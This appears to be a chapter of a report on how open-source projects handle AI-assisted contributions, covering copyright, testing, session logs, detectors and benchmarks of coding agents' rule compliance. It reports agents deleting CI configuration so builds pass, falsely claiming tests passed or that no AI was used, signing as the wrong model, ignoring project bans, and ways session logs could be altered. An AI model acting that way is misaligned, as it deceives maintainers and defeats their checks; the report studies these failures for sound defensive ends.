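AI output raises three legal questions: whether the contributor can claim copyright in it, whether it copies someone else's code, and whether the tool's terms restrict what the contributor may do with it. A favourable answer to one does not settle the other two.

In the United States, copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office's March 2023 guidance, which LPAR quotes, lets people who use AI "claim copyright protection for their own contributions" to a work. When they register the work, they must identify any AI-generated material that is more than trivial. In January 2025 the Office concluded that prompts alone don't normally give a user enough control to count as the author. A person can still hold copyright in parts they wrote, creative changes they made, or an original arrangement of the material.

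US courts have upheld the requirement that a copyrighted work have a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture with his AI system as its sole author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case a year later. Because Thaler had named no human author, the ruling doesn't establish how much a programmer must add to an agent's work for it to qualify for copyright.

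The same AI-generated contribution could have a copyright owner in one country and none in another. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture because the user had made creative choices through prompts and settings. The case concerned an image, and other Chinese courts needn't treat code the same way.

OpenInfra notes that public-domain material is compatible with every open-source licence, so projects can include code that nobody owns without a licence conflict. Such code is a problem for projects that want to control how others use their code. The kernel uses the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to make its source code available under the same licence. A copyright owner can enforce that condition only for material that copyright protects.

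LPAR overstates the risk when it argues that unlabelled AI code will make the GPL unenforceable and let companies turn Linux into proprietary software. The kernel contains decades of human work, which stays under copyright even when AI code sits next to it. The post's point about evidence is stronger. If a company copied a recent part of the kernel that was largely AI-generated, the developers might have to show which lines a person had written, which would be harder without labels.

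### Could it contain someone else's code?

A model sometimes repeats a passage from its training data almost word for word, which researchers call recitation. Copyright protects the way a programmer expresses a method, not the method itself. Dana's agent can therefore write a cache that works like an existing one, but it may not copy a substantial protected part of that program without permission.

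The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* accepts AI-generated code on the condition that, if the output includes someone else's work, contributors provide attribution and the licence terms and confirm that a licence or other permission allows them to contribute the work. Some tools can flag or suppress output that resembles known code, and OpenInfra tells contributors to turn these features on where available. However, a tool can find matches only in the code it searches, and Help Net Security notes that the output itself does not show when a model has reproduced restrictively licensed code.

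A court ruling that permits training a model doesn't necessarily permit what the model later produces. In June 2025, a US federal judge found in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception to copyright. The plaintiffs did not claim that the model's answers to users copied their books.

In *Doe v. GitHub*, a case closer to programming, programmers sued over the coding assistant Copilot. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed their claims that it stripped copyright notices from code, because they hadn't shown that its output was identical to their work. The judge let claims about breach of open-source licences continue and allowed an appeal over the dismissed ones.

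In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court took a stricter view of memorised text. ChatGPT had reproduced song lyrics in response to simple prompts, and the court ruled for GEMA, an organisation that manages music rights. It found that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by storing the lyrics in its models and by reproducing them, and held the company responsible rather than its users. OpenAI could still appeal. Song lyrics are also easier to recognise than a few lines of ordinary code, and the user in that case hadn't published the output under an open-source licence, as Dana would.

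Maintainers have to decide what to accept before the courts settle these questions, which LWN said in 2025 would probably take years. It also said that a successful claim could expose the kernel to another dispute like SCO's. Levin said that, in the meantime, kernel developers were implicitly following the Linux Foundation's guidance.

Debian developer Thorsten Glaser proposed a rule that wouldn't depend on finding copied passages. Under his text, which he resubmitted in February 2026, AI output could "at most be as free as the model itself", so work made with a proprietary model could not enter the main part of Debian's archive, which contains only free software. In the mailing-list thread *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), another participant objected that this would exclude the Linux kernel, Python, LLVM and everything that depends on them, since these projects accept AI-assisted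 work. Debian could hardly exist without them.

### Do the tool's terms restrict its use?

A contributor's contract with an AI vendor can prevent them from submitting generated code under an open-source licence, even if the code is original. OpenInfra warns that some vendors may keep the copyright in the code, which would leave the contributor unable to license it. A vendor could also claim no ownership but restrict how customers use the output. For example, a ban on using it in competing products would conflict with open-source licences, which let anyone use the software for any purpose.

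The Linux Foundation asks contributors to make sure that no such restriction applies. To do this, they need to read the terms for their particular tool and subscription, which may differ between a personal account and an employer's. The foundation also tells contributors to follow any rules their employer has. Maintainers could check the vendor's published terms themselves, but only if they know which tool the contributor used, and a label reading "Assisted-by: LLM" doesn't identify it.

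## How a project can check that its rules were kept

Suppose Dana writes that she has reviewed the cache her agent wrote, understands it and has run the tests. The maintainers can run the tests themselves, question her, ask for a record of what the agent did, or try to work out from the text and code whether an agent was involved. Running the tests gives the firmest evidence, but only about the code, and doesn't show whether Dana reviewed or understood it. Guessing whether an agent was involved needs no cooperation from her but gives the weakest evidence.

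### Testing the work

Most projects run automated jobs on every pull request, which is called continuous integration (CI). The jobs compile the code, run the tests and check the style, regardless of who wrote the change. Some projects also use software to check the pull request's description. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) gives the example of refined-github, a browser extension, where a bot closes pull requests without proof of testing.

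A project can also measure reliability the same way regardless of who or what wrote the code. Fuzz testing feeds random input to software and checks whether it crashes or hangs. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) reports that utilities written by agents under a programmer's direction failed such tests less often than the versions in standard repositories. But fuzz testing would probably miss the fault in Dana's cache, because the library returns the old numbers without crashing.

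An agent can also get past a check by changing it. Raskin and colleagues found a pull request to uptime-kuma, a monitoring tool, that removed the CI configuration so that the build would pass. Maintainers can guard against this by running the checks from a copy that contributors can't edit, and by reviewing any change to tests or build files separately. Qi and colleagues found that tests often pass on the code as it was before the change too, so even tests the agent hasn't altered may prove little.

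A test result can go out of date as well. If Dana runs the tests and then edits the function that opens files, her statement that they pass describes code that no longer exists. In *Assay*, Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026) tie each such claim to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the code it covers and everything that code depends on. Any edit to either changes the hash, and the claim lapses until someone runs the test again. This keeps the claim current but does not improve a useless test.

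AI reviewers can look for faults that no test covers, but they also raise false alarms. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that review agents designed to find every hidden issue can report so many spurious ones that the real issues are hard to pick out. The study tested two leading models of early 2026, so current reviewers may do better. A project that required an AI reviewer's approval before merging would still have to decide how many real faults it was willing to miss to reduce the false alarms contributors had to investigate.

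### Why bug reports can face stricter rules than code

Tests help explain why some of the projects that Robles and German studied accept AI-written code but not AI-written bug reports. A bug report is often harder to check than code, even though code is riskier to accept because it ends up on users' machines.

A bug report is harder to check than a patch, which a computer can run within minutes. If a report says the spreadsheet library crashes on a certain file, and the maintainer opens a similar file without trouble, the bug may not exist, or it may appear only with another operating system, an older version or an unusual setting. One successful reproduction confirms a bug, but even many failed attempts don't quite rule it out. Security reports are worse because maintainers can't safely put them off. This helps explain why poor AI reports did enough damage for curl to close its paid programme.

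Someone who reports a crash they have hit can say what they were doing at the time, send the file and try a fix. An agent that has only read the code may report a failure that no user could trigger. Raskin and colleagues saw this problem in patches too. They classed 46 pull requests as speculative, meaning that the changes fixed faults that never occur in practice or added features nobody had discussed.

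Much of the difference disappears if the report includes a short program that triggers the bug, since a machine can run that as easily as a test. Requiring such a program would directly reduce the work of checking reports, whereas a ban on AI-written reports also excludes those from an agent that has found a real bug and can demonstrate it. LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* requires contributors to read and review AI-generated issues and security reports before submitting them, just as they must with code.

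### Asking the contributor

Tests can't show whether anyone understands the change, so LLVM's maintainers rely on conversation. Contributors "should be able to answer questions about their work during review", and under the policy, whatever their tools produced counts as their own writing. The *AI Usage Policy* of webpack, which packages JavaScript for web browsers, adopts the same wording. If Dana has never looked at her cache's code, she can't answer reviewers' questions from her own knowledge.

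Manita and Amari interpret LLVM's rule as requiring contributors to answer questions without going back to the AI, and they gave the rule their top score for human oversight partly for that reason. The policy's text only discourages people from passing a maintainer's feedback to a model, because doing so doesn't help them grow. It lets contributors use any tool they like and submit AI-written text that they have reviewed. Dana could apparently ask her agent about the cache, check its explanation against the code and post it.

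Other projects do insist that a person write review replies or other text. For example, according to Raskin and colleagues, the maintainers of typescript-eslint, a tool that checks TypeScript code for mistakes, accept AI-generated code but want a human to write the description.

A maintainer can still learn about the code from a good answer, even if a model drafted it. If Dana replies that the cache compares modification times, the maintainer can check whether it does. But her answer is much weaker evidence that she understands the code, because her agent can search the whole repository and may well explain the cache better than she could. Requiring her to use her own words doesn't help much if nobody can verify that she wrote them.

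Questioning contributors still catches careless ones, because a reply that contradicts the code shows that nobody checked the reply. Some of Zig's contributors were caught this way. But questioning can no longer show that a contributor understands the work, and as models improve, it will presumably catch fewer careless people.

A live call would be harder to fake than a written exchange, but it would take far more of a volunteer's time and be hard on people who live in distant time zones or who read English better than they speak it. A maintainer could instead ask about things the agent wouldn't know, such as which of Dana's spreadsheets loaded slowly and what she tried first, although an agent can invent those details. The most convincing evidence is probably that Dana comes back to repair the cache when it breaks, but that happens long after the decision to merge.

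How much this matters depends on why the maintainer asked. If the maintainer only wants to get the code right, a correct explanation from a model is as useful as one from Dana. But LLVM's maintainers also want newcomers to learn enough to become maintainers themselves, and a model's explanation doesn't show that Dana has learned anything.

The two projects also handle doubtful submissions differently. LLVM's maintainers post a standard reply saying that the change doesn't appear to comply and asking the contributor to justify why it is valuable enough to review, so they don't have to prove that AI wrote anything. Webpack's maintainers warn in their policy that they may doubt a human was in the loop if a submission seems to rely heavily on AI and the contributor hasn't disclosed this. This treats a guess about where the text came from as evidence of how carefully someone reviewed it, and the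 guess may be wrong.

### Records of the agent's session

Coding agents usually log the files they open, the commands they run and the edits they make. A maintainer could use that log to see whether Dana's agent ran the tests before it reported success, or whether it opened another program's source code shortly before writing the cache. The patch alone can't show this. *TrajMark* (2026), a proposal for protecting such logs, points out that very different sessions can end in the same patch.

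The logs are long, however. In *Soei*, Khan (2026) collected 45 real coding sessions from April to October 2026. They contained 20,577 tool actions, an average of about 457 each, and 42% of the sessions spanned more than a day. A volunteer who doesn't have time to read a 400-line patch won't read logs of that length. Khan's prototype reduces the log to a ledger of events a fifth of its size, which software can verify quickly. The ledger omits the content itself, which keeps secrets out but also removes some of what a reviewer might have wanted to know.

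*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that a team building scientific software had an AI summarise the agent's log, but the summaries shortened or obscured what the agent had decided. The team suggests giving the agent standing instructions to preserve its key decisions and prompts.

Contributors can also alter the record, because they usually control the computer that holds it. *TrajMark* describes how someone could rewrite selected steps without touching the final patch, and proposes hidden marks in the agent's actions that break near any alteration, so a reader can find it. Santos (2026), in *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution*, publishes a commitment to each stage of the work on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to change afterwards. The latest of 14 entries cost the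 equivalent of about 30 cents. The entries show that a record existed and in what order they were made. They can't show that the record is true, as Santos says explicitly, so Dana could still make up a session and then register it.

A record is more trustworthy if someone other than the contributor keeps it. When a project runs the agent itself, as with GitHub's Agentic Workflows, it can save the log before anyone can edit it. Dana's agent runs on her own laptop, so the maintainers would depend on what she chooses to share. She may also have honest reasons to withhold parts of the log, since a session can include passwords, private messages or her employer's code.

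Maintainers can't learn from a log who will look after the cache, even if the log is complete and truthful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats provenance, the record of how the work came about, as separate from answerability.

### A manifest of risks and evidence

In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that contributors submit a short file of evidence with each change, without disclosing their prompts or the agent's reasoning. They first examined 50 GitHub repositories, chosen for variety, as they stood in June 2026. Nearly all had testing requirements, and 58% had instruction files that tell agents how to work in the repository. Only 10% had a way to classify contributions by risk, and 4% specified what evidence an AI-assisted or high-risk change needed.

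None of the 50 projects combined risk classes, evidence requirements, human confirmation and review conditions in one project-wide arrangement, though half had at least a fragment of an AI rule. This result partly reflects a demanding definition, because it describes the arrangement the researchers then set out to build.

Their solution, the Agent Governance Manifest, is a set of rules stored in the repository in a form that both people and agents can read. It divides the project into risk zones, which each project can define for itself. The prototype uses these:

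| Risk | What the change touches |
|---|---|
| Low | Documentation only |
| Medium | Tests and non-critical configuration |
| High | Core logic of the program |
| Critical | Login code, dependencies, automated workflows, security settings |

Dana's cache would be high risk. Her agent would look up the zone and draft an evidence package that lists the affected files, the tests it ran and their results, known limitations, any visible AI involvement and any missing evidence. Dana would correct the package and confirm that she takes responsibility for the change. A maintainer, perhaps with an agent's help, would then compare the package with the code and the rules before deciding whether to accept the change.

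Gao and colleagues tested both halves. In the first trial, 15 people each reviewed five invented contributions with the help of an AI agent. For some tasks they had only ordinary materials, such as the code changes, a description and test output, and for the others they also had the manifest's evidence and summaries. Reviewers chose the same risk label as the project in 37 of 38 cases with the manifest's materials and in 15 of 37 without them. They also rated the manifest's materials more helpful, at 6.1 against 3.3 on a seven-point scale.

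The gap in risk labels is less impressive than it looks because only the manifest's materials included a summary of the risk under the project's own scheme. The trial mainly shows that people can find a classification in the materials they are given, and often can't guess it otherwise. That is of some use to a project that wants its reviewers to notice when a harmless-looking change touches a critical file, but it isn't evidence that they would catch more bugs.

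In the second trial, a different group of 15 people prepared packages for three tasks each. Of the 45 final packages, 41 passed a strict check of their structure, and all 45 had the right risk label and review status. People changed only the fields in the agent's drafts that marked the package as final and confirmed. Perhaps the drafts needed no correction, but the result would look the same if people had confirmed them without reading them.

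Neither trial involved a real pull request, and only six of the 15 reviewers had even occasional experience of contributing to open source. Nobody measured whether the manifest saves maintainers time, whether volunteers would accept the paperwork, or how often reviewers would believe a well-organized package with false contents. The last omission is serious because an agent can fill in a form as fluently as it writes code. Gao and colleagues design for contributors who are willing to comply, and they acknowledge that stopping fabricated declarations would take other mechanisms, such as digital signatures and audits.

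### Detectors and the base rate

If Dana discloses nothing, the maintainers may try to tell from the contribution itself whether an agent wrote it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers couldn't reliably recognise machine-generated code unaided. When the researchers told the developers that code was generated, they checked it more and repaired it better, which is an argument for disclosure labels.

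Software detectors can wrongly flag people's work and miss agents' work. Suppose one flags 80% of agents' submissions (its sensitivity) and 10% of human ones (its false-positive rate). If a project receives 1,000 submissions, 400 of them from agents, the detector flags 320 agent submissions and 60 of the 600 human ones. About one in six of the 380 flags is therefore wrong, and 80 agent submissions go unflagged.

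The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of submissions that come from agents. If only 59 of the 1,000 submissions came from agents, the same detector would flag 47 of them and 94 human submissions, so two in three flags would be wrong. A maintainer therefore needs to know roughly what the base rate is to interpret a flag, but estimating it is often the reason for using a detector.

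In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) used 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories to test whether detectors could find agents' commits without their signatures. They identified the agents' commits by signature, then hid the signatures from the detectors. Agents made 5.9% of the test commits from the period when they were active. Given one random agent commit and one random human commit, the best detector on the full data gave the agent's the higher score 86% of the time. Yet only 33% of the commits it flagged came from agents, and it missed half of the agents' commits.

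Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the opposite trade-off in *From Tokens to Files*. Their detector examines the code itself to find files in which AI wrote any part. They set it to flag only 1% of human files, and it caught about 48% of the AI-involved ones on average. The table converts these rates into numbers per 1,000, assuming for this detector that 400 files involve AI.

| Detector | Involving AI, per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Human work flagged | AI work missed |
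|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 400 | 320 | 60 | 80 |
| Same example, fewer agents | 59 | 47 | 94 | 12 |
| Horikawa and colleagues, commits | 59 | 29 | 59 | 30 |
| Xu and colleagues, files | 400 | 194 | 6 | 206 |

Horikawa and colleagues couldn't be sure that humans wrote every unsigned commit. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been commits by agents whose users had removed the signature, so the true precision could be somewhat higher than 33%.

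Their detectors relied mainly on how agents describe their work. In a typical repository, the median commit message by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had 73 words, against 10 for people. When the researchers compared only commits of similar size with messages of similar length, the best detector's score for Claude Code fell from 86% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Dana could escape detection by asking her agent to keep the message short. The detector also did poorly on unfamiliar tools, scoring 52% on Claude Code's commits when that agent was left out of the training data. GPT-6 Sol, a current language model, did only about as well as the main trained detectors on a smaller sample.

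AI-generated code is harder to detect than AI-generated prose, especially when a person and a model have both worked on a file. Xu and colleagues' detector did well on files that a model had written from scratch but poorly on files where a model had filled gaps in a person's code, which is how many programmers use AI. The false alarm rate on code from before 2022 was below 1% overall, but it was about ten times the average for the worst-affected programming language. If a project applied one threshold to everyone, people who write in less common languages would bear the burden of those errors.

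Some published scores are much higher. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, reports a score of 97% for identifying which of five known agents had written a pull request. But every pull request in that test came from an agent, so it did not measure how often the system would mistake a human for one. For telling agents from people, Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, reports 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, using equal numbers of both. If agents wrote a much smaller share of a project's pull requests, the same error rates would produce many more wrong flags for each correct one. *AICD Bench* (2026) argues more broadly that good results under controlled conditions reveal little about performance on new models, other languages and code written to evade detection. Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Droid*, found that lightly "humanising" the output fooled most detectors,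 although training on a few such examples largely fixed this.

A detector can still help a maintainer choose what to read first, because a wrong flag then changes only the reading order. It is a poor basis for rejecting work or accusing someone. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 people endorsed his comment. The contributor said that AI had only completed lines of code. The public evidence doesn't show who was right, but the maintainer could have declined the pull request because of its size, whether or not AI wrote it.

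### What maintainers actually act on

Raskin and colleagues' study shows which of these checks maintainers use when they lose patience with "AI slop", a common term for low-value AI output that its sender hasn't bothered to check. The researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories for pull requests whose titles or labels contained terms such as "slop" or "ai spam", because maintainers often rename or label such pull requests this way. After removing 173 false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories, opened between July 2024 and July 2026. The monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to more than 300 in each of the last three months.

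Two projects account for 42% of the sample: transformers, a library for running AI models, and click, a Python library for command-line programs. The other 9,924 repositories may have no slop, or their maintainers may call it something else, so the study can't show how common slop is.

Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, or 0.6%. Half of the rejected ones were closed within about six hours. These figures don't show how AI contributions fare in general, because the sample consists of work that maintainers had already marked as junk. The pull requests were ordinary in size, with a median of two changed files and 37 changed lines, so a size limit would have stopped few of them.

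Only 13.9% of the flagged authors disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. These shares may not represent AI users in general, because people who disclose may be more careful and get the label less often, and some flagged authors may not have used AI at all. About 4% protested the decision, some by denying that they had used AI.

The researchers then read the discussions and sorted the reasons, of which a pull request could have several. These are some of the 24 categories:

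| Reason given | By maintainers | By bots |
|---|---|---|
| The build failed | 42 | 0 |
| Too little proof of testing | 67 | 10 |
| The fix didn't solve the problem | 64 | 0 |
| It duplicated another open pull request | 76 | 0 |
| The changes made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 0 |
| It broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 0 |
| It broke other contribution guidelines | 88 | 79 |
| The author's profile looked suspicious | 82 | 12 |
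| An AI had left its signature | 7 | 0 |
| It looked AI-generated | 117 | 54 |
| No reason given | 439 | 0 |

Maintainers almost never cited firm evidence that a contribution was AI-generated. They pointed to an AI's signature in seven cases, and many of their other reasons were faults that would also justify rejecting a human's work. The largest group of rejections, about a quarter, came with no explanation. Raskin and colleagues suspect fatigue, but say some projects may have a policy of not replying.

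The 171 cases that rested on appearance alone are the hardest to defend. A contributor can fix a failed build, but someone told that their work looks like AI has nothing to fix and no good way to prove otherwise. refined-github's bot sometimes acts on the same kind of suspicion, but it lets a human who has tested the change respond with a screenshot or a video.

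## Whether coding agents follow a project's written rules

A rule on AI saves maintainers the most work if the agent follows it before sending anything. Dana may never open the spreadsheet library's contribution guide, but her agent could read it quickly, then run the required tests, add the disclosure or tell her that the project doesn't take AI-generated code. In tests from 2026, agents rarely looked for such rules and almost never refused work because of one.

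### Where the rules are, and what an agent loads

Most projects write their AI rules for people rather than agents. Hora and colleagues searched 2,000 popular repositories and found AI policies in 228 contribution guides, 33 dedicated policy files and 34 instruction files for agents. They may have missed some of the instruction files, because they only checked those that contained the word "policy".

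Instruction files for coding agents are usually named AGENTS.md. They explain in ordinary text how to build the software, which conventions to follow and what to avoid. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports that more than 40,000 open-source projects use one. The format has no required fields and no way to confirm that an agent followed the instructions.

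At the start of a session, an agent typically loads only its own instruction file from the project's rules. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads AGENTS.md before it begins work and ignores files with other names unless the user lists them, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md and, since 18 September 2026, has loaded AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md, according to *Claude Code Memory*. A rule in CONTRIBUTING or in the pull request template (the form that pre-fills a new pull request's description) therefore reaches the model only if the agent opens that file.

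Some projects split their rules across several documents. In llama.cpp, an agent that loads AGENTS.md learns what it may not do and which steps a person must do, but the rules on disclosure and testing are in the contribution guide and the template.

### RepoComplianceBench

In July 2026, Yang, He and Zhou, who had earlier compared the policies of 67 projects, published a direct test of agents' behaviour, *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*. They collected 455 AI rules from 102 communities and used them to build a benchmark, RepoComplianceBench. It has 106 real issues, most of them simple bugs, from 49 repositories. Each issue tests one rule that was in force before the project resolved the issue.

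| Kind of rule | What the project requires | What counted as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No AI-generated contributions | The agent declined and gave the project's policy as its reason. |
| Disclose | A statement that AI was used | The agent named the company whose model it was really running. |
| Verify | Certain checks before submission | The agent ran at least one of the checks, even if the check failed. |
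| Hand off | A person performs a particular step | The agent left that step to a person. |

The agent received the issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix, with the later history removed so that it couldn't look up the answer. It had its normal tools and internet access. Its task was to produce commits and a pull request description, as it would for a real contribution. The researchers varied how much help it got:

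- **No help.** The repository was unchanged.
- **Reminder.** A sentence in AGENTS.md told the agent that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the project's AI policy, but not what the policy was.
- **Rule quoted.** AGENTS.md contained the exact rule.
- **Feedback.** If the agent broke the rule without help, it received one message that named the rule and asked it to correct the submission.

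In the reminder and quotation conditions, the researchers made sure that every agent loaded the file automatically.

Software first checked directly observable facts, such as which commands the agent had run. A language model then answered a fixed list of questions about the rest and had to cite evidence from the session. Uncertain answers and partial compliance counted as failures. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand to calibrate the model, and people later audited randomly chosen verdicts and found no errors.

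### What the four agents did

Each column of the table names a model and, in brackets, the software that runs it as an agent. The table gives counts for refusal and handoff, where the numbers are very small, and percentages for the rest. The feedback percentages include runs that complied without help.

| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (OpenCode) | GPT-5.3-Codex (Codex) | GPT-5.5 (Codex) | Sonnet 4.6 (Claude Code) |
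|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No help | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| | Reminder | 0 of 28 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| | Rule quoted | 0 of 27 | 0 of 29 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| | Feedback | 4 of 27 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Disclose | No help | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| | Reminder | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| | Rule quoted | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| | Feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
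| Verify | No help | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| | Reminder | 48% | 8% | 84% | 46% |
| | Rule quoted | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| | Feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Hand off | No help | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
| | Feedback | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 10 |

Without help, the agents opened the relevant policy in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), excluding runs where the rule was already in a file they loaded automatically. Of the 248 violations in those 347 runs, 242 occurred without the agent opening the policy. The unaided scores for disclosure and verification therefore mostly reflect each agent's default behavior. For example, GPT-5.5 usually ran the tests anyway, while GPT-5.3-Codex usually didn't.

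Feedback worked well at getting agents to run the checks. GPT-5.3-Codex had almost never run them on its own, but it did so in all 27 cases where it received a message to run them. The paper's introduction also attributes this improvement to reminders and quotations, but the table shows that they made almost no difference to verification. They did increase disclosure for most of the agents.

Some disclosures were false. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes signed their work as "Claude", an unrelated company's model. This is the main reason feedback raised GPT-5.3-Codex's disclosure score to only 55%. Agents also ticked template boxes stating that no AI was used, or wrote that all tests passed when no such test appeared in the log. A maintainer who checked only that the disclosure field was filled in would have accepted all of these.

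According to the abstract, agents "never refuse to contribute" to projects that ban AI, under any condition, but the table shows rare refusals. GPT-5.5 declined three times in 30 when it was shown the ban, and Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its work seven times in 30 after feedback.

### How much the numbers can bear

With about 30 runs in each cell, a difference of one or two runs is noise. A score of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 11.6%, and 0 out of 9 with a handoff rate as high as 33.6%. Yang and colleagues also argue that more capable models are more resistant to withdrawing their work, since GPT-5.5 withdrew none of its contributions and GPT-5.3-Codex withdrew two. That difference is too small to support the claim, and GPT-5.5 was also the only model that declined when AGENTS.md quoted the ban.

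The agents also never submitted anything. The researchers treated finished commits and a completed description as a submission, which is reasonable for an autonomous agent. But many operators review the result before sending it and could still have withheld it. Dana is free to change her own copy of the library whatever its maintainers think of AI. An agent that wrote her fix and warned her not to submit it would have respected most bans but probably failed this test, because partial compliance counted as failure.

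All four models are also old by the standards of the field, since their developers have released stronger ones.

### Later tests

*SWE-CC*, a larger benchmark published in October, includes some newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) turned the documentation of 12 projects into 823 automatic checks and applied them to 8,000 runs by four models. They gave agents the addresses of the policy documents and told them to look there before starting. Agents tried to fetch a document in only 28.9% of runs, with rates ranging from about 3% to 76% depending on the model and the software running it.

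Of the eight categories of rule, agents did worst on those about AI contributions, following 15–21% of the ones that applied. When Dang and colleagues put all the rules in a local file, which agents opened in 92% of runs, that figure rose to 27–31%, while compliance with rules on commits rose from about 60% to nearly 90%. Part of the gap arises because 18 of the 823 checks, most of them from AI policies, require something only a person can do, such as certifying that a human has read the change. The researchers don't report refusals separately.

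The wording of a rule also affects whether agents follow it. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) put one harmless rule in the instruction files of 86 tasks, telling the agent to mark every Python function it added or changed with a certain comment. They worded the rule in four ways and counted a session as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

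| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment..." | 78% | 72% | 7% | 1% |
| The same, with a reason | 77% | 49% | 20% | 1% |
| "If you add or modify a function..." | 64% | 36% | 1% | 0% |
| "Never add or modify a function without..." | 71% | 17% | 0% | 0% |

Maintainers often write disclosure rules as conditions, such as "if you used AI, say so". In a file that only agents load, they could drop the condition and write "add an Assisted-by line to every commit". But the experiment tested only one sentence for each style, so another wording in the same style might do better or worse.

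Both of these studies set agents artificial tasks. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) instead compared 2,053 instructions from real projects with the commits agents had made to them. Agents always followed 54% of the instructions and never followed 37%. The measurements are rough, because about three in ten of the checking programs the researchers inspected didn't test the instruction correctly, and half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits. Many of these agents were presumably working for the same people who wrote the instructions, so a conflict between an agent's operator and the project can't explain every failure.

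### Whose instruction counts

A project's ban on AI-generated pull requests can conflict with a user's instructions. If a developer asks her agent to fix a bug and prepare a pull request for a project with such a ban, the agent has to decide whether to follow her request or the project's rule.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system-level rules, the instructions of the developer who built the application, the user's instructions, and finally default guidelines. Text that the agent finds with a tool has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some. This includes a contribution guide that the agent opens during its work, so Dana's request outranks the guide. AGENTS.md reaches the model by a different route, but according to the format's website, as quoted by Lossless Group, "explicit user chat prompts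 override everything".

This ranking makes sense for security, because an agent that obeyed any text it found could end up following an attacker's instructions, like the one hidden in a design document in the earlier example.

But the agent can take a ban into account without obeying it as a command. If Dana wants her fix merged, she needs to know that the maintainers will close the pull request. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in details their users left out, while carefully controlling effects on the outside world. Opening a pull request on a stranger's project is one such effect. The agent could finish the fix, tell Dana about the ban and ask what she wants to do. It would face a conflict only if she told it to submit the fix anyway.

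Yang and colleagues explain the failures differently. They observe that agents readily add a step to their work but resist undoing it, and suspect that training rewards finishing the task and never rewards stopping. Reluctance to undo work can't fully explain the failures. When AGENTS.md quoted the ban, agents had it before they wrote any code, so they had nothing to undo, yet they declined in only 3 of 116 runs. The training explanation fits the results better, but the benchmark doesn't test it.

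### Enforce bans outside the agent, or build them in?

Yang and colleagues conclude that a project with a ban or a step reserved for people must enforce it outside the agent. They suggest making a person review every change, stopping the merge automatically, or having a bot close AI-written pull requests. Outside enforcement works well for some reserved steps, since a platform can block a merge until a particular person approves it. A ban is harder to enforce, because a bot can't reliably recognise undisclosed AI work.

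The software that runs the agent could check for a project's AI policy before opening a pull request and show the operator any ban it found. It could also write the model's name into the disclosure, as Yang and colleagues recommend, which would end the false signatures.

They doubt that anything inside this software can make models refuse reliably, because no message consistently gets a model to give up finished work. But Anthropic, which describes its instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration", tells users who want to block an action to use a hook, a small program that can stop the action whatever the model does. A hook could hold back pull requests to projects that ban AI-generated contributions, even if the model always tried to submit them.

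Building agents to defer to projects has its own problems. Someone could plant a false ban to obstruct legitimate work, although an agent that stops to ask does far less damage than one that carries out a planted command. An agent could also apply a ban too broadly, for example by refusing even to open OpenJDK's repository when the project allows private use of AI. Dana also controls her own computer, so she can remove the hook, switch to another agent, or copy the patch and submit it by hand.

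A pause before submission would therefore mainly help with operators who have never read the policy. They would answer one question, and the maintainers would avoid an unwanted pull request. An operator who knows about the ban can still evade it, and the project then has to rely on its own checks and on holding that person responsible.

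## Limits on who may submit, and their cost to newcomers

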